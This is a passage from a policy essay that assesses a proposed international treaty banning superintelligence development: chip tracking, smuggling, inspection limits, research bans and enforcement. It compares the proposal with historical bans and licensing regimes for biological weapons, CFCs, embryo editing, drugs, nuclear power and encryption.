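At home, the American government could start with a few companies. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But even a small part of the remainder is a lot of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated the world's stock in January 2026 at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that computing capacity has been growing 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, the stock would approach 40 million in January 2027. If inspectors accounted for 99% of it, the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s would still be unaccounted for.

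New chips are easier to track than old ones. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them, and two or three companies make most of the memory they need. Scher guessed that about three factories make the main component of nearly all AI chips. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. China's industry is growing but still small. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

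American export controls show how easily people can lose track of chips after a sale. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald 2026) describes a Singaporean company, Megaspeed, that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented many of them to Chinese firms. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, enough power for about a million H100s and the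 buildings that house them.

A hidden cluster of 50,000 H100s could exceed the treaty's limit in under six hours and match Grok 4's training run in about four months. It would draw about 70 megawatts, which satellites would have a good chance of detecting. The treaty would also oblige China's government to look for such clusters, which would help against private smugglers but not if the government was hiding the chips itself.

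For that case the draft provides challenge inspections, in which a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours. The procedure has a serious flaw because the treaty's Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus. The council's founding members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its spies or treat the veto as an admission of guilt.

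### Telling training from ordinary use

Inspectors at a declared site would have to check that the chips were running existing models and not training a new one. In a large training run, groups of chips work on different data and repeatedly exchange their proposed adjustments to the weights, which requires fast connections between the groups. Answering users' questions requires much less communication between groups. Inspectors could therefore restrict the connections between groups of, say, 64 chips, which would make large training runs very slow but hardly affect ordinary use.

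Operators could also declare what their chips had computed, and inspectors could rerun a small sample elsewhere to see whether the results matched. Cameras and measurements of power and heat would provide further evidence. In the long run, the chips might report their own activity, but a government that owns them could tamper with the reports. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chips that resist tampering. If inspectors could not verify how a site was using its chips, the operator would have to switch them off.

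Scher conceded that this is early-stage research. The restrictions on connections would stop working if developers learned to train models with little communication between chips. Reinforcement learning is also a problem because the model spends much of its training producing answers, which can look like ordinary use.

The treaty also assumes that existing models are safe to run. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think it obvious that any existing model could do much to bring superintelligence closer. That assumption is much weaker if METR is right that AI now speeds up AI research. Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that detecting forbidden research by an existing model is much harder than detecting the training of a new one, and that controls on use would be more invasive. A treaty signed today would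 probably need such controls, which could mean monitoring what people ask their models to do.

### Better algorithms and published models

Better training methods also shrink the largest cluster that is safe to leave unmonitored. Scher and colleagues assume that methods improve threefold each year. If 16 H100s are safe today, the limit would fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Eventually an ordinary home computer would exceed it, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years' progress at that rate.

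The draft therefore also restricts research on better ways of training general-purpose models, methods for training across scattered sites, and the design of more efficient AI chips. Governments could not fund, host, publish or teach this research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain legal.

To verify the research ban, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Officials could manage to monitor that many people. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a handful of them could look for an alternative to neural networks on ordinary computers. Scher called verification of the ban one of the plan's weak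 points.

No treaty can recall published models, because people around the world already have copies of the weights. The draft allows people to keep using them and limits only further training, to 10²³ operations. That limit would be hard to enforce, because a set of 16 H100s, which would not have to be monitored, could reach it in about ten weeks. The experiments on restoring supposedly deleted knowledge also suggest that some harmful changes need far less training. The limit might stop people from turning a published model into a much more capable one, but it would not make the model safe.

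### Sanctions, sabotage and air strikes

Each country would set its own penalties for companies and researchers. The Sanders–Casar bill, for example, includes prison terms. A government suspected of cheating would have five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, require the country to give up chips or call for sanctions. China or the United States could presumably block a finding against itself, because the Council would decide by consensus.

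As a last resort, any member could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which include cyber-sabotage, seizing chips and bombing data centres. It would have to publish its reasons, its targets and its conditions for stopping, and other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Members could still attack it after it left if there was credible evidence that it was working on superintelligence.

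These threats would probably deter a small country. They are much less credible between China and the United States, the two countries that matter most, because bombing a data centre in either one means attacking a nuclear power. A government might do it if it were certain that the alternative was extinction, but its evidence would more likely be inconclusive, such as heat from a building and an informer's report.

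### If one country stops alone

Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. Critics therefore call a national ban unilateral disarmament. The country that stops gives up its lead in a technology with obvious military uses and is still in danger if a rival builds superintelligence. Even Gary Marcus, who thinks a pause may be necessary, opposes a permanent ban by one country.

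The six months is how long a Chinese company would need to reach today's frontier; building superintelligence could take much longer. China would also be short of chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, and that a major Huawei data centre has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad make up almost half of China's total, and Washington could try harder to cut off both. Chinese companies would also have no new American models to learn from.

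An American ban might therefore delay superintelligence by more than six months, though nobody can say how much more. But it would use up the American lead, one of the main things Washington has to bargain with, and some researchers would move to countries where they could continue. This is a good reason to seek an agreement before stopping, or to make a pause conditional on China's response.

Supporters of a treaty reply that neither country has anything to gain from winning. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the companion website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book that inspired the draft, describes AI development as "a race to suicide". It argues that leaders who understood this would keep to a treaty to save their own lives. But it concedes that a reckless government might go ahead if it saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing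 everyone. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% risk of extinction is enough to justify the treaty, but the page's concession suggests that such a risk may not be enough to make governments obey it.

Suppose a leader counts building superintelligence successfully as a gain of 1 and extinction as a loss of 5. If the risk of extinction is 10%, going ahead is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5, or 0.4, so the leader prefers it to nobody building superintelligence. If the risk is 20%, the result is −0.2, and the leader prefers that everybody stop. However, a leader who expects a rival to go ahead anyway faces much the same risk either way, and may decide to try to win. A treaty therefore needs leaders who are frightened enough to want a halt, and inspections good enough to convince them that the other side has halted too.

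### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have begun to talk, but not about anything like this treaty. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", a misleading name because, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains, "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese government's English statement refers to an "AI Dialogue".

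A week later, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had rejected appeals for closer cooperation and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says they discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant, and that the United States had tightened chip export controls just before the meeting. They also agreed to keep humans in charge of military decisions, though Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side explained how this would work.

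Scher and colleagues outline steps toward their treaty, starting with joint declarations and secure channels between officials. The United States and China have taken a few of those early steps, but they have not publicly agreed to count chips, limit training or admit inspectors. Export policy is also moving away from the cooperation a treaty would require. Nanos and colleagues wrote on 4 December that the United States had begun to escalate its restrictions and that more legislation was coming. China might also object that a treaty would preserve the American advantage, because the United States could keep using about seven times as much computing power as China to run existing models. China would probably want more chips in return for signing.

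### Research, speech and state power

The research rules would affect many people who do not want to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and try to exempt anything aimed at a particular application. But a student who finds a faster way to train a model on medical scans may also have found a faster way to train language models. The draft would provide a secure system for reporting such accidental discoveries, and the student might then be unable to publish. Researchers would also have to answer questions from officials of a foreign government, although officials from their own government could attend.

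In the United States, a ban on publishing or teaching such work would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Courts are especially hostile to rules that block publication in advance. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such a restriction is constitutional. In 1999, in *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal appeals court held that requiring a licence to publish encryption code abroad violated the First Amendment. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so the law remains unsettled.

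Congress could more easily defend in court limits on chips and training runs, which are not speech in any ordinary sense, or a refusal to fund certain research. But people could still share better training methods, which usually fit in a few pages.

Critics also worry about giving governments so much power. Officials would know where almost every powerful AI chip was and what it was doing, and Scher and colleagues mention optional switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters. The ban would have no end date. Since amendments require consensus on the Executive Council, either country could keep the limits in place even after researchers had learned to build superintelligence safely.

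Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, somewhere between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They also propose safeguards such as narrow legal powers and public reporting. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from the book's website, adds that governments already ban dangerous technologies without becoming totalitarian, and that the treaty would forbid governments, too, from building superintelligence. It argues that a ban would hardly affect ordinary people if it came soon, while AI development still requires huge numbers of specialised chips, but that a laptop might be enough in ten years.

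That is a fair answer as long as enforcement means inspecting data centres. It is less reassuring about the later years of a long ban, because surveillance stays limited only if the research ban works. If methods kept improving in secret, governments would have to choose between searching people's homes and giving up on the treaty. The comparison with a company ruling the world also depends on superintelligence being close. If it is 50 years away, people would live under these controls for decades before anyone was close to building it.

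### How much of this a licence would need

Developers could try to train without a required licence, so a licensing authority needs some of the same monitoring as a ban. The amount depends mainly on the threshold. If the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, a cluster of 1,000 H100s would take three years to reach it in an illegal run, so the authority could concentrate on sites with several thousand chips or more, which are fairly easy to find. If it is 10²⁴, a cluster of 100 could reach it in four months. Enforcing a licence at that lower threshold would require almost as thorough a search as MIRI's ban, while a ban at 10²⁶ could leave small clusters alone.

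| Task | Licence above 10²⁶ operations | MIRI's treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Finding chips | Large data centres | Every cluster above 16 H100s |
| Checking how owners use them | Company records, with spot checks | Continuous monitoring at every declared site |
| Restricting research | Not needed at first | Needed from the start |
| Judging whether a model is safe | Needed for every application | Needed only for exceptions and medium-sized runs |
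| Inspecting other countries | Needed only if the licence is meant to stop foreign developers | Essential |

Licensing also gives companies that expect approval less reason to cheat than a ban would, because they have no need to hide their chips. Companies that expect a refusal have the same motive to cheat as under a ban, and if the authority reviews applications rigorously, these are likely to be the companies with the most dangerous models.

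Better algorithms would make a licence harder to police too. After four years of improvement at the same threefold annual rate, a training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations would produce a model that takes 10²⁶ today. The authority would then have to search for clusters of 100 chips, restrict research, or let some dangerous models go unlicensed.

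## What earlier bans and licensing systems achieved

Both sides of the AI debate draw on governments' decades of experience in policing dangerous technologies. In *The Futility of Prohibition*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly lists crossbows, vaccines and the internet among the inventions that authorities have widely banned, and argues that it is very hard to say no to a technology. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists counterexamples, including the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments started or considered, most of which they abandoned. Both lists could easily be extended, so it is more useful to examine a few cases closely.

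### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons of mass destruction. Its members may not develop, produce or keep germs and toxins as weapons, but may keep them for peaceful purposes such as making vaccines. Britain's original draft included on-site inspections and a ban on research. The United States and the Soviet Union deleted both when they negotiated the final text, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014).

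The United States had announced the end of its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. Tucker (2002) explains in *A Farewell to Germs* that American officials doubted these weapons were much use to a country with nuclear weapons, and feared that poorer countries would copy them. Soviet leaders reached the opposite conclusion and approved a massive expansion of their programme in late 1971, months before signing the treaty. It grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, some of which could have started producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to.

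For years the West had no proof of the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The clearest evidence came when the director of a Soviet laboratory defected in 1989, 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Moscow as many as 15 times to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev, who knew about it, repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, but talks about visits to Russia's military laboratories collapsed in 1996, and Leitenberg reported that the three main ones were still closed to outsiders as of 2014.

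According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the treaty has 189 members, and any of them can ask the Security Council to investigate a breach. Russia can veto that request, much as China or the United States could veto an inspection under MIRI's draft AI treaty. The State Department's *2025 Arms Control Treaty Compliance Report* accuses Russia and North Korea of running offensive programmes and raises concerns about China and Iran. If that is right, nearly all members comply, though many probably never wanted such weapons.

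Governments have tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) recounts that the United States rejected a draft protocol in 2001, partly because it thought its measures would not catch cheats. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that members were still negotiating over compliance and verification in August 2026.

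The main lesson for AI is that a government can run an enormous secret programme under a ban that nobody inspects. With AI, the consequences could be worse than in this case, because a secret attempt to build superintelligence could cause a catastrophe simply by succeeding, whereas a stock of anthrax does most of its damage if somebody decides to use it.

### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Members tightened it in 1990 and 1992, requiring rich countries to stop nearly all production by 1996. Developing countries got financial help and more time. Members could not trade CFCs with countries that stayed out, and every country eventually joined.

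The Montreal Protocol has largely worked. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was among the smallest in decades. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for international control of advanced AI, cites the protocol as a precedent.

But stopping was unusually cheap. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, yet they brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it could hope to sell the replacements, whereas an AI company would be giving up the future of its main product. But not all the good substitutes were ready in 1987. The political scientist Edward Parson shows in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that companies developed many of them quickly once the treaty made clear they would have to. A supporter of an AI ban could reasonably hope that companies would likewise put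 more effort into specialised medical systems or AI that only answers questions.

The United States also had good reason to act whatever other countries did. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the law professor Cass Sunstein cites American government estimates that controlling CFCs would cost the country $21 billion. The benefits, mainly from preventing skin cancer, would be about $3.6 trillion if other countries joined and still about $1.4 trillion if they did not. A country that stops AI development alone does not get a similar benefit, because a rival's superintelligence could still kill its citizens.

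Scientists can detect violations of the ban on ozone-depleting gases by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018, researchers led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 25% since 2012. A second team traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell back. Discovering the violation took about six years, a delay the ozone layer could withstand but one that would be far too long for an illegal AI training run.

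The protocol still lets companies use some ozone-depleting chemicals as ingredients for other products. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) warns that leaks of these chemicals, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade. Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments agreed to cut those too, and the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) says this will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. A limit on training compute could similarly lead developers to look for more efficient methods that are harder to police.

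### Cloned and edited babies

After scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, dozens of countries banned human reproductive cloning. The United Nations could agree only on a non-binding declaration, in 2005, and the United States still has no federal ban. Yet nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby.

Bans on human cloning may be only part of the reason no one is known to have cloned a child. Primates are difficult to clone. In 2018, researchers in Shanghai announced the first monkeys cloned by the method used for Dolly the sheep. They had transferred 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy animals. Few parents or doctors would accept those odds for a child, and no government expects a military advantage from cloning.

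Editing an embryo's genes is easier, and the edits pass to later generations. Baylis and colleagues (2020) found in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies forbade starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and that none expressly allowed it. The United States has an unusual form of ban. Its licensing system still exists, but since December 2015 Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering applications for trials.

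In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born later. Chinese guidelines had forbidden the procedure since 2003 but carried no criminal penalty. Several American scientists knew or suspected what He was planning and did not alert the authorities. A court later found that his team had forged its ethical approval, and it sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China then made implanting edited embryos a crime.

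Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and no laboratory is known to have repeated it. The ban could remain effective after this first violation because only three children were put at risk. A ban on superintelligence might have to prevent every violation, because a single one could endanger everyone, and imprisoning those responsible would not help. The case also supports giving whistleblowers protection and somewhere to report, because colleagues knew about the plan long before any inspector did.

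### Drug approval after 1962

Thalidomide, the morning-sickness drug that Tegmark cited in the debate with Dean Ball, harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide. Officials counted 17 in the United States, where the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had kept the drug off the market by repeatedly asking for better safety data. West Germany, which had no comparable review, had around 5,000 cases. The United States had about four times as many births, so sales at a similar rate there might have harmed about 20,000 children.

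Frances Kelsey of the FDA kept thalidomide off the US market under a 1938 law, which required companies to submit evidence of safety but let them start selling if the FDA did not object in time. In 1962 Congress required the FDA to approve a drug before sale and companies to prove in controlled trials that it works. The thalidomide case is therefore good evidence for checking safety before sale, but it is of little help in judging whether the stricter 1962 law did more good than harm.

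In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the harm done by the 1962 US law that required companies to prove new drugs worked. Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman's model of the drug market predicted that the earlier rate would have continued, so he attributed the whole fall to the law. He thought few of the missing drugs would have been ineffective, and estimated that the law hurt patients about as much as a 5 to 10% tax on medicines.

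Other researchers have disputed this. Introductions of new drugs had started to fall before 1962, and they fell in other countries too. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, compared the United States with Britain, which had a looser system. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If American productivity would have fallen as much as Britain's anyway, American regulation cut it roughly in half, a serious loss but much smaller than the full American decline.

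Peltzman probably also underestimated how many useless drugs were on sale. The FDA reviewed products it had approved between 1938 and 1962 on safety alone. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 (about 31%) ineffective.

Delays in licensing can lead to deaths as well as financial losses. A 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees, hire more reviewers and work to deadlines. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Tomas Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the resulting faster reviews saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while dangerous drugs approved under the new system caused the loss of at most 56,000. But *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed the data in that study. These results suggest that an AI regulator should speed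 up its reviews by hiring people, and be wary of deadlines that pressure tired reviewers to approve applications.

Licensing also seems to have favoured large companies. The economist Lacy Glenn Thomas found in *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990) that FDA rules severely reduced innovation at small drug companies but mostly didn't affect large ones, which gained sales from the weaker competition.

The FDA can license AI with a narrow purpose. *Certified Safe* notes that the agency had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024. Frontier models are much harder to assess than these devices or drugs. A drug trial exposes a limited number of volunteers, doctors can count who recovers, and a drug cannot detect that it is being tested and behave differently. The agency can also withdraw a bad drug after approving it. The painkiller Vioxx was on sale for five years before its maker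 withdrew it in 2004, and FDA researchers estimated that it had caused at least 88,000 cases of serious heart disease. The failure was terrible, but the regulator could correct it. The record of drug licensing therefore offers little reassurance about products for which a single mistaken approval could not be reversed.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power has one of the best safety records of any major energy source. Our World in Data, a research project based at Oxford, estimates that it has caused about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, including those from Chernobyl and Fukushima, compared with about 25 for coal, mostly from air pollution. Licensing probably helped. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 lacked the strong containment building that Western regulators required, and the Soviet Union had no independent regulator that could insist on one.

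Critics say that regulators made nuclear power safe by making it too expensive to build. Some supporters of an AI ban agree. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that heavy regulation "essentially destroyed" the American nuclear industry, and that the FDA kills far more people than it saves. It uses both as evidence that governments can slow a technology when they want to. The examples support that claim, but they also give reason to doubt that officials will know when to stop adding restrictions.

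Regulation was only part of the problem for American nuclear power. Utilities were cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s, before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly and interest rates had risen. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes more than half of the rise in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as the supervision of workers, though safety rules may have caused some of those costs.

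The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia show how hard it is to separate the causes of delays and cost overruns. The regulator licensed them in February 2012 after about four years of review. The owners then expected to spend about $14 billion and finish by 2017. They finished in 2024 at a cost of more than $30 billion, and most of the overrun came after the licence, following design changes, poor workmanship and the bankruptcy of the main contractor.

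A ban on nuclear power can also do harm. Germany decided in 2011 to close all its reactors, and replaced much of their output with electricity from coal and gas. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2019) estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. A regulator that counts only the accidents it prevents will miss deaths like these. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by ignoring the medicines a blocked model would have helped develop.

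### Five conditions for a ban to hold

The ban on CFCs and the restraint on cloning and embryo editing have held better than the ban on biological weapons. Five conditions seem to affect how well such limits hold. The ratings in the table are rough judgements.

| Condition | Biological weapons | CFCs | Cloned or edited babies | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The banned thing is recognisable | Poor; the same germs and equipment make vaccines | Good | Good | Good for large training runs, poor for dangerous abilities |
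| Few can produce it | Mixed | Good | Mixed; many clinics, few with the skill | Good now, but getting worse |
| Users have tolerable substitutes | Good for countries with nuclear weapons | Good | Good for most parents | Disputed |
| Outsiders can detect violations | Poor | Good, but slow | Mixed | Good for large data centres, poor for small clusters and research |
| Armies have little use for it | Disputed at the time | Good | Good | Poor |

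Frontier AI comes closest to meeting the first two conditions if the law targets computing power. Scher and colleagues accept that bans are not usually the best way to handle dangerous technologies, but think chips make this one practical. Kaplan's objection, that nobody can tell dangerous research from ordinary research, applies more to their limits on research than to their limits on chips.

The two sides disagree about whether today's chatbots and specialised medical AI could substitute for the general systems that a ban would prevent. Nobody can settle this from history, because those systems do not exist yet.

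The same uncertainty may also help supporters. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that rules can prevent an innovation much more easily than they can stop an existing one from spreading, because imitators already have the designs and can see the benefits. Superintelligence has not been built, so there is nothing to copy yet, although the methods that might lead to it are already widespread.

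Detection and military value are the hardest conditions to meet. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 military technologies, some in more than one period. They asked whether a rival could tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armies and industries used each one. Wide use makes inspections risky because inspectors may learn other secrets. Their results, counted by case, are as follows.

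| Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | Is the technology widely used? | Cases with an arms control agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 2 of 2 |
| Yes | Yes | 16 of 16 |
| No | No | 3 of 6 |
| No | Yes | 1 of 5 |

The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement in the last row. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to belong in the same row, and suggest that governments regulate how countries use AI rather than which AI they possess. They acknowledge that governments could then respond only after the damage is done, which is no help against superintelligence.

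Supporters of MIRI's treaty could reasonably reply that inspectors would not need to tell military from civilian AI, because the treaty would ban all large training runs. That could move AI into the second row, where every case produced some agreement. But many of those agreements only limited numbers or types of weapon, and victors imposed three of them on defeated countries. Governments also checked compliance mostly through their own intelligence or restricted inspections, while MIRI wants continuous monitoring inside data centres that hold commercial and military secrets.

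Nuclear weapons show that high military value does not rule out a ban. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids most countries to build them and provides for inspections of civilian nuclear sites. Only nine countries have them today. One explanation, reported in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), is that the treaty became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. But the treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union keep their arsenals, whereas an AI treaty would require the two leading powers to give up what they are competing to build. The closer precedent is the American Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected because it thought the plan would preserve American dominance. China could object to a freeze on AI for the same reason.

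### How much the precedents prove

Five conditions that can each hold or fail give 32 possible combinations, but there are only a handful of well-studied bans. Someone who already knows how each ban turned out can nearly always find a set of conditions that fits the outcomes. The ratings above have this weakness, and Vaynman and Volpe's have it to a lesser extent because they cover more cases and use written scoring rules.

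Maas points out that people remember the weapons that governments built and forget those they abandoned, so they may underestimate how often restraint works. But governments abandoned some technologies because they were expensive or useless, and counting those as successful restraint overstates how often it works. In one of Maas's examples, nobody built mechanised sawmills in England for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. This suggests that uncertainty about the law can deter investors and slow a technology even without inspectors.

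None of the main cases here concerns software. Factories have to manufacture every tonne of CFCs, but anyone with a copy of a model's weights can make another in minutes. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) treats encryption as a close parallel because it also consists of algorithms that run on ordinary computers and have many legitimate uses. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated for three years before dropping the case, and the government lifted most of the controls in 2000. Encryption never needed a large data centre, so the comparison is too pessimistic about controlling the training of new frontier models, but it is much closer for models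 whose weights are already public.
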